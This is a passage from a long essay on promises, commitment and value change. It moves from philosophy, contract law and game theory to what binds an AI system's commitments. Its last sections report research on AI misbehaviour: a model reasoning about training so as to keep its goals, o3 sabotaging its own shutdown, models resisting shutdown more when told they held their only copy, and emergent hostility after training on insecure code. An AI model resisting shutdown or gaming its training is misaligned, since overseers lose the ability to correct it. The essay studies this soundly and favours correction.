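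Margaret Gilbert thinks that the promisor and promisee make a joint commitment, which is more than the sum of two personal decisions, so the promisor can't dissolve it by changing her mind. Ending it would presumably take both of them. That fits ordinary cases, in which the promisor wants to be released and the promisee agrees. It would also let the nobleman's wife resist her husband without claiming that he is someone else, since she can refuse to end their joint commitment.

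The theories differ more when the person who received the promise is gone. As Liberman points out, promises to people who have since died are a problem for Owens, because nobody is left to hold the authority, and for Scanlon, because the dead can't be disappointed. If the wife really thinks of the young man as dead, these theories make it harder to explain why she is bound. A theory based on a social practice has less difficulty, as long as the practice includes promises to the dying.

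The obligation to keep a promise can be outweighed. A woman who pledged money to a movement she now considers cruel may still have some obligation to pay, but her reasons for not paying could easily be stronger. An incumbent firm that no longer wants revenge has no obligation to fight, because its threat gave the entrant no right to a price war. A resolution arguably doesn't bind its maker either, since she can release herself from it. Moral obligation therefore mainly supports promises, rather than threats or resolutions.

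### Promising while expecting to change

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), Marušić imagines a couple about to marry who know how many marriages end in divorce and have no evidence that theirs will be different. If they believe that they will stay together, they seem irrational, because they believe it against the evidence. If they don't believe it, their promise seems insincere, because someone who says "I will, I promise" is also saying that she *will*.

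Marušić's solution is that when an action is up to people, they can settle whether they will do it by deciding instead of predicting. Marshall's interview with him, *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, gives the example of a runner who has an 80 percent chance of getting a marathon place through a lottery, and an 80 percent chance of running if she gets one. The lottery isn't up to her, so she can decide to run only on condition that she wins a place. But it would make no sense to decide to run on condition that she runs. She should ask whether running is worth the effort, and if it is, she can believe that she will do it. Her past failures still matter, because they show how hard it will be and how much she needs to train.

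He also rejects the more cautious promise only to try. A husband who promises to "try to be faithful" suggests that something might prevent him from being faithful, when only his own choice could.

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, disagree. Someone making a private decision may do well not to dwell on the odds, but a promise invites another person to rely on it, and that person may need to plan for failure. Their example is a piano student whose teacher wants her to promise to practice for three hours every day until a recital. She can honestly promise to try, since her willpower is limited and she has other things to do. They think it is irresponsible for a woman to promise to wait for a lover going to war unless she has some reason, such as a plan, to believe that she will do better than most people. *The Promising Puzzle* similarly argues that promising against the evidence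 is always morally problematic, but that the evidence often supports a promise even when many other people have failed to keep one like it.

D'Cruz and Kalef seem right about the first player, who has to rely on the promise. That player needs a better than even chance of repayment, and the promisor's decision to repay improves the odds only if people usually carry out such decisions. Marušić is more convincing about the promisor, who can't merely predict whether she will repay.

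Nearly all these examples involve temptation rather than value drift. The promisor can't decide today what she will care about in ten years, so by Marušić's test, drift is more like the lottery than the race. She therefore can't responsibly promise to keep *caring* about the first player, although couples do promise to keep loving each other. But repaying him will still be up to her after she has stopped caring. She can sincerely say that she may not want to repay him by then but will do it anyway. This would mislead him only if she also had reason to expect to stop taking her promises seriously.

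### When courts decline to enforce

In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi argues that philosophers of promising assume too quickly that binding oneself enhances one's autonomy. People have limited knowledge, so they ought to keep revising their values, and an old promise favours the earlier values over the revised ones. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel had suggested that promisors can soften this by adding conditions, and that people close to them often have a duty to release them from promises that turn out badly. Bagchi replies that a promisor with no doubts won't think to add conditions, and that "I promise unless I change my mind" promises nothing. A duty to release someone also seems to require a reason the other person can recognise, and a private change of values may not provide one.

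Bagchi doesn't conclude that people should break their promises. People can make many promises or few, depending on whether they value stability or would rather keep revising their lives. But everyone depends on contracts, so she thinks a liberal state shouldn't treat constancy as the right ideal for all by enforcing a promise just because someone made it. The law still shouldn't let people impose losses on others whenever they change their minds. In practice, courts often award money instead of ordering performance, so if the promisor no longer wants to help, the first player might get compensation but not the promised week of work.

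*Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a 2000 Massachusetts case. A couple having fertility treatment signed a clinic's form on which the wife had written that she would get their frozen embryos if they separated. She later had twins. When the couple divorced, she wanted to use the four remaining embryos and he objected. The court found that the form wasn't a binding agreement between the two of them, but added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement that forced a person to become a parent against his will.

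Matsumura calls the reasoning in this and similar cases the "different selves rationale", because the courts protect a later self from an earlier self's choice. He mainly objects that both choices were about parenthood, and the courts don't explain why the later one should count for more. Nothing unforeseen had happened either, since the form expressly covered separation. The courts' reasoning could also excuse people from punishment for old crimes, and it makes it harder for couples to rely on each other when they plan to have children.

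This is a strong objection to the rationale, though not necessarily to the result. A court could refuse to impose parenthood because it is a heavy, lifelong burden, without suggesting that the husband had become someone else. It would then also have to consider the wife's loss, which was serious because she had lost both fallopian tubes as a result of earlier pregnancies. A New York court had enforced a similar form two years earlier. Someone making such an agreement should probably not count on the law to hold the other person to it.

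### Why people keep their word

Two laboratory experiments looked at what people do when neither law nor reputation holds them to a promise. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had strangers play a trust game once. If the first player stayed out, each got $5. If he joined, the second player could take $14 and leave him nothing, or she could keep $10 and roll a die. If she rolled, he got $12, or nothing if the die showed a one. This protected her reputation, because a first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether she had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

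When she rolls, he gets $10 on average. He gives up $5 by coming in, so he gains $5 if she rolls and loses $5 if she doesn't. As in the trust game at the start, he needs a better than even chance that she will roll. Without messages, 44 percent of second players rolled. When second players could first send a message, which many used to promise to roll, 67 percent rolled. The share of first players who came in rose from 56 to 74 percent.

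Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. People dislike letting others down, and a promise raises what the other person expects. Second players who rolled tended to think their partners expected it. But they might have thought so because they meant to roll anyway, or they might have rolled because they cared about the promise itself.

Christoph Vanberg separated these explanations in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). His subjects played a similar game, exchanging messages in pairs before learning which of them would make the decision. He then switched half of the partners and told only the people who had to decide. They could read the messages their new partner had received, so they knew whether that partner was expecting someone to keep a promise. Nearly three quarters of those who had made a promise to their current partner rolled, compared with a little over half of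 those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else. Both groups thought their partners expected about the same.

Disappointed expectations therefore can't explain the whole effect, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises. But the result is compatible with Scanlon's theory, which places the obligation on whoever *created* the expectation. It also doesn't show whether these people were more like Ann, who would feel guilty about breaking her word, or Beth, who cares about the promise itself.

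The switched players suggest how a promisor might behave if she thinks an earlier self made her promise. They knew their partner was relying on a promise, but someone else had made it, and many felt free to take the money. If people treat their earlier selves' promises in the same way, a promisor who believes she has become someone new is less likely to keep her promise than one who believes she has merely changed her mind.

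### What an obligation adds to credibility

An obligation can outlast every value that led someone to make a promise, but it affects what she does only if she still cares about her obligations or someone else enforces them. This helps an observer because the promiser may lose the values that led her to promise and still care about keeping her word. For example, a man may tire of his business partner in a year but care about keeping his own promises for the rest of his life.

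Suppose that each period the promisor has a 0.1 chance of losing her concern for the first player and a separate 0.02 chance of losing her respect for promises. If she loses only her concern, she repays two times in three, about as often as the strangers who could send messages. If she loses both, she never repays. Under these assumptions, the first player can rely on her for twenty periods, compared with six if concern were her only reason to repay. The strangers' behaviour is only a rough guide, since they had to keep their word for minutes rather than years.

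The figure of twenty periods also depends on the two losses being independent. They may often be independent when values drift, but someone who deliberately changes her can cause both losses at once. If the relative who wants to inherit slips her a pill that ends her respect for promises, none of the main theories implies that her debt is cancelled. The first player could still demand repayment, but would have much less reason to expect it.

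## Agents that can show others their decision rule

So far the first player has had to guess what the promisor will do from what she says, what she has done and what she seems to care about. If he could read the rule she will decide by, and it was "repay anyone who has helped me", the rule would serve as her promise and he wouldn't need to know why she has it. People can't show each other their rules this directly, though a government comes a little closer when it publishes a constitution. But anyone with a copy of a computer program's code can read it or run it.

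In the trust game, only the promisor's decision rule needs to be readable, because the first player acts before she does. When both players act at once, each would like its choice to depend on the other's, and it is less obvious how both can do that.

### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers games in which each player submits a program that chooses her action. Each program can read the others' source code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain if she alone switches programs.

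His main example is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so without programs both defect. If both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

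Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could get if the others tried to minimize her payoff, which here is 1. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, which gives them 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. Readable rules therefore make agreement possible but don't determine which agreement the players will reach.

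The arrangement is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In Filan's podcast episode *49* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of someone who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". This rule is equivalent to the original, but the two programs would defect against each other. An agent that relies on copies would lose cooperation if it changed at all, even in ways that have nothing to do with the agreement.

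### Programs that prove or simulate

A sturdier program bases its choice on what the other program will do, rather than on how the other's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, and defect otherwise. This seems circular when such a program meets its own copy, since each would have to prove that the other will find a proof.

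A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Suppose it were provable that both programs cooperate. Each program would then find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program therefore finds the proof and cooperates. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but the argument still works if both search through long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

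The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Two copies of "Cooperate unless I can prove that the other will defect" prove that they will defect, and do, even though this rule sounds more generous than the cautious "Defect unless I can prove that the other will cooperate." The two rules are the same program with the actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when the generous program meets the cautious one, the generous one cooperates and gets 0, while the cautious one defects and gets 4. The swap means that they must do opposite things, and the cautious program can't be the only one to cooperate, since it would first need a proof that the other will cooperate, which would be false.

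Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Running the network to see what it does is much easier, but if two programs each simply ran the other, neither would ever finish.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple solution. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program. One simulates the other, which simulates the first again, and so on, but each run has a one in ten chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain ends after nine simulations on average. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and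 get 3.

A player who submits a program that always defects meets cooperation only one time in ten, and gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. A player whose program cooperates half the time gets 2.15. The constant defector gets 1 + 3ε, so always defecting is better than cooperating only if ε is above two thirds. A smaller ε lowers the defector's payoff but requires more simulations. At ε = 0.01, the defector gets 1.03, but two cooperating programs run 99 simulations on average.

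| | Exact copy | Copy with a comment added | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Proving program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Simulating program, ε = 0.1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 90% of the time |

Oesterheld's later note shows that proving and simulating programs also cooperate with each other, so two people who have never spoken can choose different designs and their programs will still cooperate. Games with three or more players are harder for simulating programs. Each program has to simulate at least two others, which each simulate at least two more, so the number of simulations grows faster than a small ε can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they stop at the same point. They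 also proved that simulating programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

Both designs allow the agent to change a good deal. If a cooperator's values change and she rewrites most of her code, a partner that uses proof or simulation will still cooperate, as long as it can still establish that she will cooperate with it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit imagined that his car had broken down in the desert at night. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, which he can't pay until he gets there. In this example, Parfit never does what he believes will be worse for him, and a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He knows that once he is home, paying will only make him worse off. The driver can tell that Parfit won't pay, and leaves him in the desert.

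*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns numbers to the case. The hitchhiker will die unless someone rescues her, which she counts as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. If the driver is equally accurate about honest people, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly from the 1 percent chance that the driver wrongly leaves her behind. One who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. The hitchhiker who would pay does better as long as the driver's accuracy is even slightly above 50 percent.

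Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, so she shouldn't pay once she is in the city. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. If she accepts this, she is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer and can't sincerely promise to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the hitchhiker should pay the driver, and that she needs no bond, reputation or change of values to do it. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed function and asks which output would be best. The driver predicts the hitchhiker's decision by modelling the same function. Two good calculators that add 6288 and 1048 give the same answer without either affecting the other, and the driver's forecast matches the hitchhiker's decision in the same way. So when the hitchhiker considers not paying, she has to imagine that her function's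 output is not to pay, that the driver predicted this, and that she is still in the desert. Under updateless decision theory she should also pay, but because that is the policy that would have looked best before she learned that she had been rescued.

A causal decision theorist can object, much as Parfit did to Gauthier, that the case just rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the driver doesn't care how the hitchhiker reasons, only whether she will pay. They share Gauthier's complaint about theories that advise people to stop following them, but some causal decision theorists see nothing wrong with a theory that does this. Functional decision theory also has a gap, which its inventors admit. It requires agents to reason about what would follow if a function had an output that it logically cannot have, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do so.

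A harder objection comes from a case called Bomb, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses. An agent has to take one of two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. The right box is safe, but she must pay a small fee to take it. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though she can see the bomb, because agents who would take that box almost never find a bomb in it. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic decision theorists have mostly not taken the theory very seriously, which is easy to understand given verdicts like this one.

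The hitchhiker's decision to pay can be justified without the whole theory. After paying, she is $1,000 poorer but alive, which is far better than if she had made no credible promise. Paying therefore passes Gauthier's 1994 test, which taking the bomb fails.

### Whether the rule shown is the rule that runs

All this depends on others seeing the rule that the agent will run, and on nobody replacing that rule before it runs.

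The first condition fails if both players can make their programs do anything they like without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Testing a program instead of reading it may not help much, because the program can behave well in every test and differently in the real game. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Partial transparency still helps. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation the players could sustain.

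Tennenholtz meets the second condition by having a computer hold the programs. This arrangement works like Schelling's messenger, whom nobody can recall before the deadline. The program will still cooperate even if the person who wrote it changes values or goes bankrupt. The binding force therefore comes largely from whoever controls the computer.

An agent that stores its own decision rule has no such keeper. If the promisor can rewrite her rule after the first player has helped, the reversion problem returns. Even if she can't, the rule may drift or someone else may edit it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an agent shouldn't imagine her decision function giving different answers on different days, any more than she would imagine this of a sum. That is true of any given function, but the hitchhiker might be running a different one by the time she reaches the city. The driver therefore has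 to predict which function she will be running when she is due to pay.

So the hazard of change matters as much here as it did when nobody could read the promisor's rule. With a hazard of 0.1, the first player could rely on her for six periods if he was sure of her present values. If inspection is right only nine times in ten, and a promisor whose rule he has misread never repays, the limit falls to five. Inspecting her again later doesn't extend the limit, because he has to help before the wait begins. If he inspects her halfway through, he might only learn that he has lost his 5, unless he can help in instalments and stop when her rule changes. He doesn't need her whole identity to last, only the part of her rule that governs this debt and whatever keeps her from rewriting that part.

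### Racing to commit first

An agent that can show others its rule can make threats as easily as promises. Suppose the incumbent and the entrant in the threat game can each publish a rule that nobody can alter. If the incumbent first publishes "fight anyone who enters", the entrant reads it and stays out, and the incumbent gets 10. If the entrant first publishes "enter regardless of the incumbent's rule", the incumbent does best to accommodate, and each gets 4. Each gains by publishing first, so each has a reason to hurry, a situation called a commitment race.

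Locking in a rule can end badly for both sides. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the other has already locked in its rule. The entrant expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 from locking in entry and 0 from staying out. The incumbent expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 from locking in a fight and 4 from accommodating. So both lock in, and the entrant gets −2 and the incumbent −1.

Agents that can show each other their decision rules might still commit without looking at the other's rule first. DiGiovanni explains why in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. An agent that looks before committing is probably willing to adjust to what it finds, so the other side has an incentive to write a rule that demands more from any agent that looked. Looking avoids conflict but gets the agent a worse deal, so it may prefer to commit without looking if it is willing to risk conflict. A program that lowers its demand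 whenever the two sides' demands clash has the same weakness, because the other side can demand more from such programs. Following the same decision theory is not enough to solve the problem, because the two sides may still model their situation differently or have different evidence.

More careful conditions can help prevent exploitation. DiGiovanni describes "renegotiation programs", which reconsider only if the other side would have demanded just as much from a program that never reconsidered. If the other side demands more because the program might reconsider, the program doesn't reconsider.

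Conditional commitments are common outside computer science too. In a legal contract, each party binds itself on condition that the other does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival who undercuts such a shop wins no customers from it, so the promises can keep every shop's price as high as a monopolist's. The shops benefit from being able to rely on each other, but their customers pay higher prices.

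### Threats and surrogate goals

An agent that reveals its decision rule also reveals what it fears and how much it would give up to avoid it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a man whose blackmailer wants hush money. The man could expose her, but his own secret would come out too, which would hurt him more than paying. Functional decision theory tells him to expose her anyway. If she can tell beforehand that he would do this, she has no reason to blackmail him. But if she misreads him, or has already committed to blackmailing everyone, he suffers the greater harm and gains nothing from his policy this time.

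A surrogate goal is meant to limit the harm when a threat is carried out. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn the promisor's barn, which is worth 8 to her, unless she pays 5. She pays nine times in ten. Otherwise the negotiation fails and he burns the barn, so her expected loss is 5.3. Now suppose she visibly comes to care about an ugly vase as much as she cares about the barn, and responds to threats against it in exactly the same way. He can threaten the vase instead. He collects as often as before, but when the negotiation fails he smashes the vase. The vase is worth nothing by her original values, so her expected loss by those values falls to 4.5. This is an example of what DiGiovanni calls a safe Pareto improvement, which he considers among the most promising ways to reduce the harm from conflict between AI systems.

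She has to care about the vase for its own sake. If she only pretends to care, or cares only because it protects the barn, she has no reason to pay when he threatens it, and he will go back to threatening the barn. But if she does care, losing the vase will hurt her as much as losing the barn would have, so she is better off only by the values she had when she adopted the goal. MacIntosh recommended the same bargain to the selfish promisor, and it seems reasonable here too, since by her old values the barn matters and the vase doesn't.

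A more practical worry is that smashing a vase is easier than burning a barn and carries a lighter sentence, so she may receive more threats than before. If she gives in more readily over the vase than over the barn, she will attract even more threats. If she gives in less readily, the extortionist will prefer to threaten the barn. An extortionist who committed himself before looking at her goals may never learn about the vase.

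The goal also has to last. Bostrom wrote that an agent might have reason to drop goals that matter very rarely, and she hardly ever needs this one. The next extortionist will threaten the barn if he can see that she has stopped caring about the vase.

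## What is bound when an AI system makes a commitment

The programs in Tennenholtz's game were short enough for another program to read. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training, and nobody can predict much about what the model will do by reading them. People rely on such systems anyway. Suppose a printing firm uses a language model rented from a developer to answer its customers. On 3 May the system promises a bookseller that 500 catalogues will reach her by 3 June. On 20 May the developer replaces the model with a newer version. If the catalogues don't arrive, it isn't obvious who has broken the promise to her.

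### Four candidates for the promisor

She might have been dealing with the weights, with one running instance of the model, with the character it presented, or with the firm.

The weights are the easiest candidate to identify, because they are a file that someone can copy and store. But the same weights serve thousands of customers at once and can produce very different behaviour with each. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly for this reason. If the weights made the promise, the promisor stopped work on 20 May. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights, but weights can't deliver catalogues while they are in storage.

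Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, even if successive steps run on machines in New York, Texas and California. These steps are connected because the model stores intermediate results as it processes each word and draws on them later. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began. If another model took over after the first two words of the line, it would have only the text so far, and might end with "habit" instead. The same model on a different machine would rebuild almost the same plan.

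On this view the update ends the promisor, even if the conversation continues on the bookseller's screen. The promise reaches the new model through the transcript, as it might reach a new manager through a predecessor's letters. Chalmers prefers to identify the AI with a "thread", a series of instances that carry on a conversation in turn, and a thread could survive the update. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for any lasting partner to exist, and calls the appearance of one an illusion.

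Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on character. On the first, a new mind begins whenever the character changes partway through a conversation. On the second, every conversation in which a given model presents a given character belongs to the same mind. On this second view, the mind that made the bookseller a promise would also be talking to thousands of other people, and it would have no record of her order in nearly all of those conversations.

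People can recognise a character without knowing whose it is. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares this to hearing an unfamiliar guitar solo and finding it typical of David Gilmour. Another model or a human parodist could write something very like Claude, and Claude could lose its recognisable manner within a single conversation. Loi doesn't claim to have shown that people can recognise Claude without its favourite phrases, and proposes blind tests to find out. If the system sounds the same to the bookseller on 21 May, she has some evidence of how it will treat her, but none that it has a record of her order. A rival printer's system would have no obligation to her even if it sounded the same.

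| Promisor | After the update | Who would have to deliver | Whom she can hold to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | In storage or deleted | A model that no longer serves customers | Nobody |
| The instance | Ended | Nobody, unless its successor takes on the promise | Nobody |
| The character | Survives if the new model presents it | Any system that presents it | Nobody in particular |
| The firm | Unchanged | The firm | The firm |

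Of the candidates, only the firm has a printing press or money the customer could claim, so for an ordinary order she doesn't need to know which theory of AI minds is true.

### Giving the promise a lasting owner

It isn't always easy to find a firm to hold to the commitment. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to do this.

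Arbel and colleagues define "thin" identification as tracing an AI system's act to a responsible human, which would be enough for the bookseller. "Thick" identification means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the systems themselves a reason to behave. They illustrate the need for it with identical twins. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Likewise, penalizing one instance of an AI system won't deter it if its copies share its goals and remain free to pursue them.

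They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The bookseller would check the signature on her order and could ignore which instance had sent it. The company would still owe her the catalogues even if it later replaced every model it used. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

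Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to look after the company's money, because almost any goal requires resources, especially computing power. If so, the threat of damages should still work after many changes in a manager's goals. It should work much less well on a manager that expects its developer to replace it next week with one that has different goals, because such a manager, like the trader about to enter a monastery, has little to lose from next month's lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues add that badly run A-corps will go bankrupt and leave better ones behind, but this does little for the customers of the bad ones.

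Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, suggest attaching an AI system's identity to a signed public record instead of its weights. They have in mind robots that keep learning after purchase. The record states what the robot is for, what it must not do, how much authority it has and who may update it. The robot can learn new skills without changing the record, but it needs its operator's signature to gain authority, move to another body or run on another supplier's model. A separate program checks the effect of each action the robot proposes and blocks any that the record doesn't allow.

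A program that blocks forbidden actions could preserve a promise not to do something through almost any change in the weights. It is less useful to the bookseller, because it can't make the system send her catalogues. Qin and colleagues also concede that their guarantee depends on the program judging effects correctly, which remains an open problem, and they disclose that they built the system in their main example. Their case against relying on training alone is stronger. Models they trained to refuse something became more cautious in general and did not learn the operator's specific rule. They also could not tell two leading models apart by testing their behaviour, so an operator might not notice if one replaced the other.

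### How an AI system's values change

The firm can alter the system most easily by editing its instructions. If the system gives priority to old orders only because a sentence in its instructions tells it to, someone can remove that priority overnight by deleting the sentence. Instructions to play a part may change a system less deeply than other methods do. In research that Beckmann and Butlin review, models that played historical figures mostly kept their own internal representations of what is true. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers had pushed deeply into the role did not.

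A long conversation can shift a system's character without any instruction to change. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity in each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The researchers then gradually turned a conversation with one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, to its own experience. Its activity moved steadily away from the assistant end of the scale, and it began to say that it was conscious. It stopped behaving this way when the researchers kept its activity from falling below a set level on that scale.

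Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a similar conversation. They asked the same model ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then altered the stored traces of its earlier replies by about 15 percent, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. On twelve other questions, its average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale where 0 is fully the assistant and 9 is fully the other character. The model seems to derive its present character partly from its record of its past character, much as Nora inferred her values from what she had done.

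Further training can change much more about a model than the behavior it targets. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. According to Beckmann and Butlin, it then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the evaluation questions, which were unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code gave no such answers. In another study, training a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious also made it averse to monitoring and shutdown. A developer that retrains a model for an unrelated reason could therefore unintentionally remove the values behind the model's promises.

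These studies show how much a system's character can change when researchers try to change it, but not how often it changes in ordinary use, so they don't supply a figure for the hazard *h*. They suggest that a constant monthly hazard is the wrong model, because the weights stay the same between updates and may then change a great deal in a day. Suppose each update has a 0.3 chance of removing the values that support a promise. The chance that those values survive is 0.7 after one update and 0.49 after two. A first player who needs a better than even chance of repayment can accept a promise that spans one update but not two, so he needs to know the developer's release schedule.

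An AI system can also break a promise without any change in its values. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes a model's ability to explain the consequences of an act from the influence those consequences have on what it does. After a long effort to get round an obstacle, a model may give the consequences little weight even though it can explain them.

### Models that reason about their own training

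The system played no part in the changes described so far. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research described a model that took such changes into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that, in transcripts of standard tests, the model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a wrong act and make similar ones more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training.

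Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of the model's habit, during training, of working out how to earn rewards. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, and so keep those goals.

Such reasoning could lead even a model with good goals to act against its own judgement. Suppose an honest model in training believes that the expected answer to a question is wrong. It might give that answer anyway, because training would penalise the honest one and so weaken its honesty. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell why the model gave it. Højmark and Newman call this kind of reasoning "update-aware" and urge developers who find it during training to disclose it publicly.

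Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that an agent would defend its goals. This is partly good news for someone relying on a promise, because a model that guards its honesty, like Beth refusing the pill, is less likely to lose it. But if a model reasons about its training, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good values. If it will preserve its honesty by giving an answer it thinks is wrong, an observer can't assume that its answers in training show what it thinks.

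A model's view of what it is may affect what it protects. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that some models describe later versions as their own future selves. Such a model has more reason to leave its successor a clear note about the bookseller's order. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions said the computer held their only copy. So at least some models seem to treat copies of themselves as a partial substitute for surviving.

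### Firm values and the need for correction

The bookseller would like a system whose values nobody can change, since *h* would then be zero. This would also protect her from outsiders, such as a customer who talks the system into a different character. But if training had given the system the wrong values, the developer could not repair them, and the system would carry out its threats just as reliably.

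Training can easily go wrong in this way. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for making a mess in the living room. The puppy may learn only to avoid making messes in that room, and nobody finds out until it gets into the bedroom. Since developers can't yet determine a model's values from its weights, they have good reason to keep the power to change those values.

The documents in which developers describe how their models should behave allow for such changes. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes OpenAI's as applying "0-3 months ahead of the present" and Anthropic's as "likely to change in important ways in the future". A developer that publishes such a statement can't also assure the bookseller that next year's model will care about the same things. Forethought nevertheless argues that today's choices will have a large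 influence on later models. If so, customers may get more continuity than the documents lead them to expect, and developers may find early mistakes harder to undo than they think.

Most commercial promises can be kept even if the developer changes the AI system. If the firm owes the catalogues, retraining the model doesn't affect the debt. A system can also make its promises on the condition that its developer may correct it, just as a person can promise to visit unless the bridge is closed. It can then resist a manipulative customer while accepting changes that carry the right signature, as in Qin and colleagues' scheme, though the bookseller still has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

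The conflict remains when a promise concerns the system's own conduct and only the system can keep it, as when it promises never to deceive the people who oversee it. The developer may want that promise to survive every update, but also wants to be able to revise the system's idea of deception if that idea turns out to be mistaken. People can't yet tell a sound value from a slightly wrong one by inspection, so for now it seems safer to let correction override the system's promises and to place the lasting obligations on firms and people.

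### Agreements between people and AI systems

Some researchers want to make bargains with AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they reason that a system that could try to seize power, but wasn't sure it would succeed, might cooperate if it had something to gain. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a version in which the system promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People promise to pay it afterwards, provided they can verify that it kept its promise and would spend the money acceptably.

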